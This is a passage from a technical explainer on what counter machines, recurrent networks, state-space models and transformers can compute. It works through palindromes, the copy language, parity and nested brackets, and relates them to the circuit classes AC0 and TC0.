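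Merrill proves a similar result about logical expressions that put the operator first, such as "or 0 1". A machine with one counter can check that an expression is well formed by adding one for each two-place operator and subtracting one for each value. The counter must reach −1 at the last symbol and not before. But no real-time counter machine can tell which of these expressions are true. A string of p operators, each "and" or "or", can take 2^p forms, and the value of the whole expression depends on which form it takes.

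### Counters with unlimited time

If there is no limit on time, a machine with two counters can recognise palindromes and do anything else a computer can do. Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, in *Real Time Counter Machines*, credit Marvin Minsky with showing in 1961 that a machine with two counters can simulate a Turing machine. *Reversible Computations of One-Way Counter Automata* (2022) gives the same result for machines that read their input only once.

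The machine can store a whole stack as one number, with 1 representing the empty stack. To push a, it doubles the number, and to push b, it doubles the number and adds one. Starting from 1, pushing a and then b gives 2 and then 5. To pop, the machine halves the number and looks at the remainder, which is 1 if the top item was b and 0 if it was a. Halving 5 gives 2 with remainder 1, so the top item was b. Halving 2 gives 1 with remainder 0, so the next item was a and the stack is now empty. The machine uses the second counter as working space. To double a number, it repeatedly subtracts one from the first counter and adds two to the second until the first reaches zero.

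This is enough to recognise marked palindromes, but the numbers double with every letter. If the first half has 40 letters, the last push alone takes more than a trillion steps.

A counter machine that can move back and forth over its input is much faster. With one counter, it can record a letter's distance from the left end, compare that letter with the one at the same distance from the right end, and repeat this for each pair, which takes on the order of n² steps. Fischer and colleagues reduce the time for marked palindromes to about n²/log n by encoding several letters as one number and carrying them across the marker together. With 1,024 letters on each side, the machine carries ten per trip. They also prove that no counter machine can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method needs at least three counters. Petersen (2012), in *Bounded Counter Languages*, achieves the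 same speed with two and conjectures that one would not be enough.

### The copy language

Chomsky's three examples in 1956 were a^n b^n, the mirror-image language and the copy language ww. For ww, a stack returns the letters in the wrong order. Suppose the machine is reading abab, has pushed ab and has correctly guessed the middle. The next letter is a, but b is on top of the stack. To reach the a underneath, the machine must pop the b, which it will need one step later.

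The pumping lemma for context-free languages shows that no other strategy would work. In the string a^N b^N a^N b^N, with N again greater than p, deleting two pieces from a stretch of p letters can shorten one block or two neighbouring blocks but cannot remove any block. The result still has four blocks, so it is a copy only if the first and third are the same length and the second and fourth are the same length. But the first and third blocks are too far apart for both to shrink, as are the second and fourth, so the result is not a copy. The copy language is therefore not context-free.

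A pushdown automaton can recognise the strings that are *not* copies, according to Korea University's lecture slides *Examples of PDA* (2026). No string of odd length is a copy. A string of even length is not a copy if it splits into two pieces of odd length with different middle letters, as abba splits into a and bba. The machine guesses the two middles and the boundary between the pieces, and uses its stack only to check that each middle is halfway through its piece. So a pushdown automaton can recognise the non-copies even though it cannot recognise the copies. This is possible only because the machine may guess. Hoogeboom and Engelfriet show that if a deterministic pushdown automaton, which cannot guess, recognises a language, another deterministic one recognises all the strings outside it.

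A second stack solves the problem. The machine pushes the first half onto one stack and then moves it letter by letter to the other, which reverses the order again and leaves the first letter of w on top. But a machine with two stacks is as powerful as a Turing machine, because the stacks can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of the current position.

Rereading the input also removes the difference between the two languages. Petersen describes a machine with one counter that recognises ww by going back and forth over the string. For each letter in the first half, it calculates the position of the matching letter in the second half, goes there and compares the two letters. The method for palindromes differs only in the position of the matching letter.

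## Recurrent networks: a fixed state and counters

A recurrent network reads a string one token at a time, as a finite automaton does. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. After each token, the network calculates a new list from the old one and the token. In the simplest version, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, the rule is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector for the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the previous state. The weights W, U and b come from training and stay the same at every step. Tanh maps each number into the range −1 to 1. After the last token, a small classifier reads the state and accepts or rejects the string.

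### The hidden state as a finite memory

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a state of m numbers with p bits each can take at most 2^(mp) values. The old state and the token determine the new state, so the network is a very large finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that two common kinds of recurrent network, at finite precision, can recognise all the regular languages and no others.

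The network needs at least 2^k states to recognise palindromes with halves of k letters over a two-letter alphabet, by the argument from first halves. If its state holds m numbers of p bits each, mp must therefore be at least k. A state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits has 16,384 bits, so the network gives the wrong answer on at least one string for every half-length above 16,384 letters. Each letter of a larger alphabet takes more bits, which lowers the limit to 3,485 letters for the 26 letters of English and 986 tokens for a vocabulary of 100,000.

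*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of this kind by splitting a string between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice runs the network over the first part and sends the hidden state to Bob, who runs it over the rest to get the answer. The state must therefore contain everything about Alice's part that could affect the answer. The proof allows any update rule, even a different one at each position, so extra weights do not help unless the state grows too.

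The bound applies only to exact recognition. A machine that may make rare mistakes needs far less memory. If a is written as 1 and b as 2, a palindrome such as abba gives the same number, 1221, in both directions, while abab gives 1212 forwards and 2121 backwards. A machine can update both numbers as it reads, storing only their remainders when divided by 1,000,003 and the remainder of the current power of ten. This takes 60 bits, however long the string. The machine accepts every palindrome and wrongly accepts only about one in a million other strings chosen at random. High accuracy on random strings is therefore no evidence that a network has stored the first half. Writing a string out in reverse takes more memory, because the state must contain every letter.

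Trained networks fall far short of 16,384 letters. A network that uses all 16 bits of a number depends on the number's last binary digit, so a tiny change in a weight can corrupt its memory. Merrill argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, is unlikely to find solutions this fragile. He suggests that training favours saturated networks, in which the squashing functions sit at their extreme values. Each number then holds about one bit, which lowers the limit for 1,024 numbers to about 1,024 letters. Reaching even that limit requires an update rule that stores the letters in order and retrieves them in reverse, and a network trained on short strings may not learn one.

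The shortfall can be large, as in an experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues where a network read a list of symbols and then a position, and had to return the symbol at that position. With 64 possible symbols, a list of 200 takes 1,200 bits to store. Recurrent networks with 256 numbers in the state could hold 4,096 bits even at 16 bits per number, yet performance fell on lists of more than 100 symbols. A one-layer transformer of width 64 was almost perfect within a few thousand training steps.

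### Comparing recurrent networks with transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues also compare how large each kind of network must be to handle strings of length N. One task is to check whether the second half of a string repeats the first. A two-layer transformer can do this with a width and precision that grow only with the logarithm of N, while a recurrent network's state must grow in proportion to N. Recognizing palindromes differs only in the order of the second half, and the same bound on the recurrent state applies.

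The comparison is justified because, as the researchers point out, people in practice compare models with the same number of weights, such as two models with seven billion each. It may still seem unfair, because a transformer keeps a vector for every token and a recurrent network keeps only one state. The transformer's advantage therefore requires memory that grows with the text.

A recurrent network of constant size can recognise strings with two kinds of brackets nested at most two deep, because it never has to remember more than two open brackets. A one-layer transformer has to grow with the length of the string to do the same, but adding a second layer removes this disadvantage.

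### Unlimited precision

The memory bound disappears if the network's values can have any number of digits. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with unlimited precision and unlimited time can simulate any Turing machine. Like the two-counter machine described earlier, their network stores a whole stack in one number, but this number, q, stays between 0 and 1. To push an a, the network replaces q with q/4 + 1/4. To push a b, it replaces q with q/4 + 3/4. Starting from q = 0, pushing a gives 0.25, and then pushing b gives 0.8125.

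If the top item is b, q is at least 3/4. If it is a, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The gap between these ranges makes it easy for the network to tell which item is on top. To pop a b, the network calculates 4q − 3, which turns 0.8125 back into 0.25. To pop an a, it calculates 4q − 1, which turns 0.25 back into 0. One stack is enough to recognize marked palindromes, at one step per letter. With two such numbers, the network has two stacks and can simulate a Turing machine.

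Weiss and colleagues object that this construction does not reflect how people use recurrent networks. A 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes, practical networks take one step per token instead of running for an unlimited time, and training is unlikely to find such a delicate arrangement. The objection about time does not matter for marked palindromes, but the other two do. Each letter uses two binary digits of q, so the construction has the same memory bound as any other network.

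As with the laptops discussed earlier, you can add memory to a network built by hand with these exact weights and run the same program. With 64-bit numbers, it could handle roughly twice as many letters. So the theorem describes a general method for recognising palindromes, but it is a poor guide to trained networks, whose weights are only approximately right. Each pop multiplies any error in q by four, so an error of one millionth grows to about one after ten pops.

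Merrill also describes a stronger result that depends on unlimited precision. If the weights can be any real numbers, recurrent networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because a single weight can encode infinitely many bits.

### How an LSTM counts

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an extra memory cell c, which it updates by the rule

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

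The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. The network calculates all three from the current token and the old hidden state. If both gates are 1, and c̃ is 1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. The cell keeps its value when f is 1 and i is 0, and resets to zero when both are 0.

Elman's network cannot count this way because tanh squashes the whole state at every step. Suppose one number in the state starts at 0, and for each a the network adds 1 and applies tanh:

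| Number of a's read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Squashed state | 0.762 | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

After a few letters, the squashed values are almost identical. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has the same problem for a different reason. Its new state is an average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, with weights that add up to one, so the state always stays in that range. The LSTM can count because its weights on the old state and the new value, called the forget and input gates, can both be 1 at once.

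Weiss and colleagues trained small networks on the strings a^n b^n with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256, and plots of its memory cells showed that it was counting. The GRU made mistakes within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38. The LSTM's counter eventually drifted because its gates were not exactly 1. For example, if a cell rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, it ends at 1 instead of 0 after a hundred of each.

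Whether an LSTM can count without limit depends on what "finite precision" means. If the total number of bits is fixed, an LSTM is a finite automaton like any other recurrent network. Weiss and colleagues fix only the number of digits after the point and let the whole-number part grow. That is a reasonable idealisation for counting, because a 32-bit floating-point cell can count exactly up to 16,777,216.

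*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks saturated networks by how many bits their state can hold after n tokens. The number is constant for Elman's network and the GRU, grows with the logarithm of n for the LSTM, and grows in proportion to n for a network with an added stack. An LSTM's counters are not enough for palindromes, by the same argument that rules out counter machines. Once the first half is longer than about 15,300 letters, even 1,024 perfect counters have too few combinations of values to give each possible first half its own.

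Networks that can count also differ in whether the count can affect their later updates. The QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM, bases its updates only on the last few tokens. Merrill and colleagues prove that a single-layer QRNN cannot recognise strings that begin with a^n b^n and continue in any way, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state. Unlike an LSTM, the QRNN cannot record that the count has returned to zero, so this information is lost as it reads more letters.

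### State-space models

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which computers can calculate for many tokens in parallel. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update as

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where each number in the state has its own multiplier A and its own increment B. The memory bound holds for these models too, since it allows any update rule. The simpler update also prevents them from doing some things that an ordinary finite automaton can do.

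Parity is an example. A single number could track it by starting at 1, flipping sign at each 1 in the input and staying the same at each 0. On 1011 it would go to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 would indicate an odd number of 1s. But Mamba's multipliers are never negative, so repeating the same update on a long run of 1s moves the number in one direction and it cannot alternate. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no model of this kind can recognise parity at finite precision, and that the regular languages these models can recognise are exactly the star-free ones, which do not involve counting in cycles.

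These models can still count upwards, so they can handle a^n b^n. They cannot tell whether a large count is odd or even, because the layers that read the state cannot reliably extract a remainder from a large number. In tests on 27 languages, Mamba learned all the star-free ones and kept its accuracy on strings up to twice as long as those in training, but it did poorly on the other regular languages. It learned the counting languages but was less accurate on longer strings. LSTMs learned all 27.

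Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, study the harder problem of tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps, as in a shell game. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough, and a one-layer recurrent network can solve it. They prove that S4 and Mamba cannot, assuming the standard conjecture that constant-depth circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The order of the swaps matters, but Mamba's multipliers give the same product in any order. In experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while one layer was enough for a recurrent network and for a modified state-space model in which each token selects a full matrix instead of separate multipliers.

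*The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to numbers whose precision grows polynomially with the length of the input. A single number could then store the whole input, so the swaps are hard because they have to be followed one after another, not because memory is lacking. By contrast, a machine can check all the mirrored pairs of a palindrome at the same time, but it needs access to every letter of the first half.

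### Mixing recurrence with attention

Several recent language models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear from 2025 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with seven billion weights and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Its recurrent layers allow negative multipliers, so they can swap two stored values. For example, they can turn the pair (3, 7) into (7, 3). The closest update without a negative multiplier gives (5, 5), which loses the order of the values. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use a similar recurrent layer without negative multipliers.

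A hybrid can provably solve a task that neither kind of layer can solve alone, under the same conjecture about circuits. The input is a list of bits, five pointers into the list, and a sequence of swaps among the pointers. The model must output the bit that the first pointer points to after all the swaps. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can look up the bit. Small models trained on the task matched the theory. The hybrid stayed accurate as the inputs grew, while the pure transformer and the pure recurrent network got worse.

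The full model also matched a comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. This is good evidence for the design, but we can't infer much from it about palindromes, which require recall rather than tracking swaps.

The memory bound still applies to the recurrent layers. Each has a state of 552,960 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits at 16 bits per number, so in principle one layer could store the first half of a very long palindrome. But the purely recurrent model in the small experiments was already losing accuracy at looking up bits as the lists grew. An attention layer avoids this bound by storing numbers for every token it has read. Merrill and colleagues put the total for a standard attention layer at about 268 million numbers for 32,000 tokens, 485 times as many as in a recurrent layer.

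A hybrid therefore escapes the bound only if its attention can reach back to the start of the string. Some models use sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, such as the last 4,096. A model that combined recurrent layers with only this kind of attention would still have a fixed-size memory, so it would fail on some sufficiently long palindromes.

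## How attention can compare mirrored letters without a stack

A machine that can reread its input can check for a palindrome without storing the first half of the string. It can start with one pointer at the first letter and another at the last, compare the two letters, move both pointers one place inwards and repeat until they meet or cross. On abba it compares the first letter with the fourth and then the second with the third. On abab it stops after one comparison, because the first letter is a and the last is b.

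This method only needs to store the two pointers. For a string of a million letters, each pointer takes 20 bits, so 40 bits are enough, while a machine that reads the string once needs at least 500,000 bits. Palindromes therefore belong to the class L. Strobl and colleagues define L using a Turing machine that can reread its input and whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Rereading did not help a finite automaton because this memory still grows, while the automaton's number of states is fixed.

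The comparisons can happen in any order because none depends on the result of another. With enough hardware, they can all happen at once, which is how a transformer can do them.

### Why the bound on finite automata does not apply

A transformer computes a vector for every token and keeps all of them. The argument from first halves shows that a machine needs at least k bits of memory after reading k letters. If each vector has 64 numbers of 16 bits each, a transformer that has read k letters holds 1,024k bits in each layer. Different first halves can leave it with different vectors, so the argument does not show that a transformer must fail.

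To find the right vector, the model still has to tell positions apart. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that distinguishing N positions takes about log N bits per token, or 20 bits for a million tokens. A token vector of 1,024 bits can distinguish 2^1024 positions.

But if the position codes can take only a fixed number of values, the bound applies again. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies transformers of this kind in which each head reads exactly one position. Its results imply that such a transformer is no stronger than a finite automaton that reads each letter together with a label that depends only on the letter's position and the string's length. All strings of the same length get the same labels, so the proof from first halves still works.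 The argument that limited precision turns a transformer into a finite automaton is therefore sound in this case.

Labels help with some non-regular languages. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, use a label that marks the middle of the string. To recognise a^n b^n, a transformer then only has to check that every letter up to the mark is an a and every later letter is a b. Marking the middle is not enough to recognise palindromes, because the transformer must also compare mirrored letters.

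### A transformer with two layers and one head

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) gives a complete construction for palindromes. The input has n tokens, including a final $ symbol, so the letter at position i mirrors the one at position n − i. Each token's vector initially contains its letter, its position i and the length n.

1. In layer 1, each letter attends to position n − i. The feed-forward network writes the mark 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they are the same. The $ attends to itself and always gets the mark 1.
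2. In layer 2, the attention score of a position is its mark, and a tie goes to the leftmost position. The $ therefore attends to the leftmost 1. The transformer accepts if that 1 is the mark on the $ itself, because then no letter has a 1.

Here is layer 1 on the strings abba$ and abab$, where n is 5:

| Position | Attends to | Letters in abba$ | Mark | Letters in abab$ | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
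| 1 | 4 | a, a | 0 | a, b | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | b, b | 0 | b, a | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | b, b | 0 | a, b | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | a, a | 0 | b, a | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | $, $ | 1 | $, $ | 1 |

In layer 2, the $ in abba$ finds the leftmost 1 at its own position, 5, so the transformer accepts. In abab$, the $ finds the leftmost 1 at position 1, so the transformer rejects.

Hao and her colleagues use the example abcca$. The middle c attends to itself and gets a 0. The letters at positions 2 and 4 don't match, and the $ attends to position 2.

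The construction compares every pair twice, which doesn't affect the result. It doesn't need a marker for the middle and, unlike a pushdown automaton, doesn't have to guess where the middle is, because n determines it.

One layer would not be enough unless it grew with the string. In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer, so no two letters are compared before that position averages them. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if Alice and Bob each hold part of the input, they can compute a one-layer transformer's answer by exchanging 3mH(p + log N) bits, where N is the length of the input, m the width, H the number of heads and p the precision. To check whether a string is a palindrome when Alice holds the first half and Bob the second, they must exchange at least N/2 bits. A layer with one head, a width of 1,024 and 16-bit numbers must therefore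 make a mistake on some string of 210,000 letters.

### Hard attention and softmax

The construction relies on heads that read a single position, but layer 2 also works if a head averages the tied positions instead of choosing the leftmost. Mismatches come in mirrored pairs whose positions add up to n. With one mismatched pair, the average position of the 1s, including the 1 on the $, is 2n/3, and with more pairs it is lower. The average equals n only if the string is a palindrome.

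Softmax is harder because it gives every position some weight. Bhattamishra and colleagues solve this problem for the task of looking up a letter by its position. They give each position a vector such that the dot product of a vector with itself is at least 3/4 and with any other is at most 1/4. A set of N such vectors needs a number of dimensions that grows only with log N, whereas exactly orthogonal vectors would need N dimensions. If the model multiplies the dot products by a factor η before applying softmax, the weight on the correct position is at least

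1 / (1 + N exp(−η/2))

With 1,000 tokens, a factor of about 16 puts three quarters of the weight on the correct position. If a counts as 0 and b as 1, the head's output is then at least 0.75 when the letter there is b and at most 0.25 when it is a, so the feed-forward network can round it. A million tokens require a factor of about 30, since a factor of 16 would guarantee only 0.3% of the weight on the correct position.

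To use this for palindromes, the vector for position i must also contain the code for position n − i, which serves as the query. Layer 2 needs a similar adjustment. If its head gives mismatched letters a score of ln n and a value of 1, and everything else a score and value of 0, the output is 0 for a palindrome and more than 2/3 for any other string.

In both layers, the scores must grow with the logarithm of the input length. A softmax model with fixed weights and bounded position codes therefore carries out this method reliably only up to some maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, make the same point about softmax approximations of hard attention in general. Svete and colleagues prove that softmax can reproduce averaging hard attention exactly if its sharpness may depend on the input length, but they leave open whether one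 fixed set of weights could do so for all lengths. These results don't establish whether training finds such weights.

### Exact positions and the length

Position codes also differ in how clearly they separate neighbouring positions. Hao and colleagues mention codes made from angles, which let a dot product test whether two positions are equal. A small change makes the dot product test for mirrored positions. Give position i the angle θᵢ = 180° × i/n and store its cosine and sine. In abba$ the four letters have angles of 36°, 72°, 108° and 144°, and each mirrored pair adds up to 180°. If the query reverses the sign of the cosine, the score of position j is

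−cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = −cos(θᵢ + θⱼ)

This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when j = n − i, so two numbers per token are enough for hard attention to find the mirrored letter.

With this code, the neighbours of the correct position score almost as high as the correct position in long inputs. They score at most 0.81 in abba$ but 0.999995 with 1,000 tokens, which a 16-bit floating-point number cannot distinguish from 1. A 32-bit number has the same problem at around 10,000 tokens. The nearly orthogonal vectors avoid this problem because the correct position always scores at least 1/2 higher than the others.

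The construction also gives every position access to n. Hao and colleagues note that n does not have to come from the position code. Since $ occurs only once, every position can attend to it in an extra layer and copy the position number of $. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes a method that does not need an end symbol. Each position averages over the whole string a value that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The feed-forward network can then turn the result, 1/n, into n.

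"Thinking Like Transformers" introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Reversing a string in RASP takes two short definitions. The first creates an attention pattern called "flip", in which each position selects its mirror position, and the second uses this pattern to fetch the letters. On the input "hey", the three positions select the third, second and first letters, which gives "yeh". Layer 1 of the palindrome construction compares this output with the original letters, position by position.

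### Causal masking, markers and blank tokens

All of this assumes that every position can attend to the whole string, which causal masking prevents. Each mirrored pair needs only one comparison, and the letter in the second half can still attend back to its partner in the first. But to locate that partner it needs the string's length, which most positions lack, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*.

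In abba$, the third letter's partner is the second letter, but only because the string has four letters. In a three-letter string its partner would be the first letter, and in a five-letter string it would be the middle letter, paired with itself. In general, the letter at position i has i possible partners at or before its own position, so covering every possible length would take i comparisons. A transformer has a fixed number of heads, so for long strings it cannot make all these comparisons separately.

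In a causally masked model, the length is not known until the final $, so only that position can use it. With two layers of eight heads, that position can look up only 16 letters. This rules out Hao and colleagues' method, though another method may exist.

A marker in the middle of the string lets attention locate each letter's partner by position. If # is at position m, the partner of a later letter at position i is at position 2m − i, which is always earlier. In ab#ba$, m is 3, so position 4 is compared with position 2, where both letters are b, and position 5 with position 1, where both are a. The $ must be at position 2m, here 6, which confirms that the two halves have the same length. This takes three layers, one to find the marker, one to compare the letters and one to collect the mismatches.

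Blank tokens after the $ also solve the problem because they can attend to the whole string. For abba$, two blanks are enough. Blank 1 reads letters 1 and 4 with two heads, blank 2 reads letters 2 and 3, and in the next layer the last blank checks for mismatches. A string of 1,000 letters needs 500 blanks.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version for transformers with averaging hard attention. A causally masked transformer can reproduce an unmasked one with the same number of layers, ℓ, if ℓn blank tokens follow the n-token input. The blanks form ℓ blocks of n tokens. In each layer, one block attends to the block before it and computes what the unmasked transformer would compute in that layer. The causal mask allows this because the whole previous block is earlier in the sequence. For the two-layer palindrome transformer and abba$, this construction uses ten blanks.

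The blanks provide extra places to compute but, unlike chain-of-thought tokens, carry no information themselves. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes blanks as less powerful than a chain of thought but more efficient, because a model can process them all in parallel.

### Palindromes as a circuit of constant depth

Logic gates can do the same parallel check. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognizing a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. AC0 is the class of languages recognized by families of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuits' depth must stay constant, and their size may grow at most polynomially with input length. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.

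Write a as 0 and b as 1. Two bits x and y are equal if both are 1 or both are 0:

(x AND y) OR (NOT x AND NOT y)

Testing whether two bits are equal takes five gates. A string of four letters is a palindrome if the first and fourth bits are equal and the second and third bits are equal, so the circuit needs two equality tests and a final AND gate, 11 gates in all. A string of 1,000 letters needs 500 tests and 2,501 gates. In both circuits, the longest path passes through only four gates: a NOT, an AND, an OR and the final AND. Palindromes are therefore in AC0. A larger alphabet needs more bits per letter, but the depth still does not depend on the length of the string.

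Hao and colleagues prove that if each attention head in a transformer reads exactly one position, every language the transformer can recognise is in AC0. Their proof depends mainly on the number of bits in each token's vector. The vector starts with the token's letter, its position and the input length n, which together take a number of bits proportional to log n. Each head adds a copy of one other token's vector, so after a fixed number of layers the total is still proportional to log n. A circuit can compute any function of c log₂ n bits from a table with n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. It finds the highest attention score by comparing all pairs of scores at the same time.

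Barceló and colleagues show that such a transformer cannot recognise every language in AC0. Some families of AC0 circuits accept every bit string in which at least two thirds of the bits are 1s and reject every string in which at most one third are, and no transformer of this kind recognises the language of any such family. So the proof that a transformer can recognise palindromes has to come from the two-layer construction, because knowing that palindromes are in AC0 is not enough.

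### Parity is harder than palindromes

A finite automaton with two states recognises parity, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC0, which means that no family of constant-depth circuits can compute it with polynomially many gates. A constant-depth circuit of unlimited size can compute it, for instance with a separate AND gate for each string that has an even number of 1s, but for 40 bits that takes about 550 billion gates. The theorem implies that a transformer whose heads each read one position cannot recognise parity, whatever its weights.

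A single mismatched pair proves that a string is not a palindrome, whatever the other letters are. With parity, no part of the string settles the answer, because changing any bit reverses it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues measure this with average sensitivity, the number of positions where a change would reverse the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For parity on 20 bits it is 20. For palindromes of 20 letters it is about 0.04, because very few strings are palindromes or one letter away from being one. (Low average sensitivity does not by itself make a language easy, as the bound on one-layer transformers shows.)

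Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer, even with softmax, grows little faster than the square root of the input length, so one layer cannot compute parity. Two layers are enough if the position codes may depend on the input length. The researchers also construct a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity without length-dependent codes and works with causal masking. Softmax transformers can do this because softmax averages carry information about the number of 1s, which puts these transformers in a larger circuit class than AC0.

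The two-layer transformer can recognise the copy language ww as easily as palindromes, although no pushdown automaton recognises this language. If each half has k letters, each letter in the first half attends to the letter k places later, and each letter in the second half attends to the letter k places earlier. The rest of the construction stays the same, except that it must also reject strings of odd length.

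| Language | Chomsky class | In AC0 | Transformer whose heads each read one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit strings with an even number of 1s | Regular | No | Impossible |
| Palindromes | Context-free | Yes | Two layers |
| Any string written twice, ww | Context-sensitive | Yes | Two layers |

The Chomsky hierarchy therefore does not rank these languages by how hard they are for a transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuit classes are a better measure, because a transformer performs a fixed number of parallel steps, like a constant-depth circuit. For a recurrent network, however, the first two rows are in the right order.

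## Counting and nested brackets in transformers

A head that reads only one position cannot count, so transformers built from such heads cannot recognise parity. Ordinary attention averages over many positions, so its output can encode a count divided by a length. Suppose a head at position i gives the same weight, 1/i, to each of the first i tokens, and open brackets have value 1 and closing brackets −1. The head then outputs the number of open brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by i. The difference before the division is the balance, or nesting depth, of the string so far.

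Softmax can do this exactly because it gives equal weights when the scores are equal, for example when the query is zero. Causal masking limits the average to the tokens up to the current position.

### Checking one kind of bracket

Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested strings with one kind of bracket. A string belongs to it if the balance never falls below 0 and ends at 0. The strings (()) and)( both contain two open and two closing brackets, but only (()) is correctly nested:

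| Position | Bracket in (()) | Balance | Average | Bracket in)( | Balance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | ( | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ( | 2 | 1 | ) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 1/3 | ) | −1 | −1/3 |
| 4 | ) | 0 | 0 | ( | 0 | 0 |

Two layers are enough to tell them apart. In layer 1, each position computes its average, and the feed-forward network writes a mark equal to the size of the average if it is negative, and 0 otherwise. In layer 2, the last position averages the marks. The transformer accepts if this result and the final balance are both 0. In `(())` every mark is 0. In `())(` the third position has the mark 1/3, so layer 2 gives 1/12 and the transformer rejects, although the balance ends at 0.

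An LSTM keeps a running count, so small errors add up from letter to letter. The transformer recomputes the balance at every position, but it has to detect smaller differences as the string grows. If the balance first reaches −1 after 999 of 1,000 brackets, the mark is about 0.001 and the output of layer 2 is about one millionth. The number of digits the network needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

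### Majority gates and TC0

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding these gates to AC0 gives the class TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines TC0 by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs.

Dyck-1 is in TC0. For a string of n brackets, n majority gates check in parallel whether any prefix has more closing brackets than open ones, and one more gate checks whether the whole string has more open brackets than closing ones. The string is correctly nested if all n + 1 gates output 0. On `())(`, the gate for the first three brackets outputs 1, because two of the three are closing brackets.

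Without majority gates this is impossible, because a circuit for Dyck-1 could be used to count. To test whether n bits contain exactly k 1s, we can write each 1 as `(` and each 0 as `)`, then add n opening brackets in front and 2k closing brackets at the end. The balance before the final 2k brackets is twice the number of 1s, so the string is correctly nested exactly when there are k of them. For 101 and k = 2, the string is `(((()())))`, which is correctly nested. Running this test in parallel for every even k and combining the results with an OR gate would compute parity in constant depth. Parity is not in AC0, so Dyck-1 is not in AC0 either.

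The same boundary separates transformers by their precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list theorems showing that transformers with a fixed number of layers and softmax or averaging hard attention recognise only languages in AC0 if each number has a fixed number of bits, and only languages in TC0 if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Dyck-1 is not in AC0, so no such transformer with a fixed number of bits per number recognises it at every length, and the extra bits make counting possible.

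A transformer with logarithmic precision stays inside TC0 because each layer does arithmetic on polynomially many short numbers. Majority gates can add many numbers in constant depth. For example, to add n bits, a circuit can test in parallel whether at least one is 1, whether at least two are, and so on up to n. Multiplication and division also take constant depth, so the total depth stays constant when the number of layers is fixed.

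Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, but they also read texts of limited length. Sixteen bits can number 65,536 positions, so logarithmic precision is a fair idealisation of current models. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision capture all of TC0 if the width of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length, so the bound is tight in that sense.

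### Several kinds of bracket

Counting is not enough to check nesting when there are two kinds of bracket. The string ([)] is incorrectly nested because the ) comes while the [ inside is still open. A machine with one counter for each kind still accepts it, because each kind has one opening and one closing bracket and neither closes too early. A machine that counts only the total depth also accepts it, since the depth goes to 1, 2, 1 and 0.

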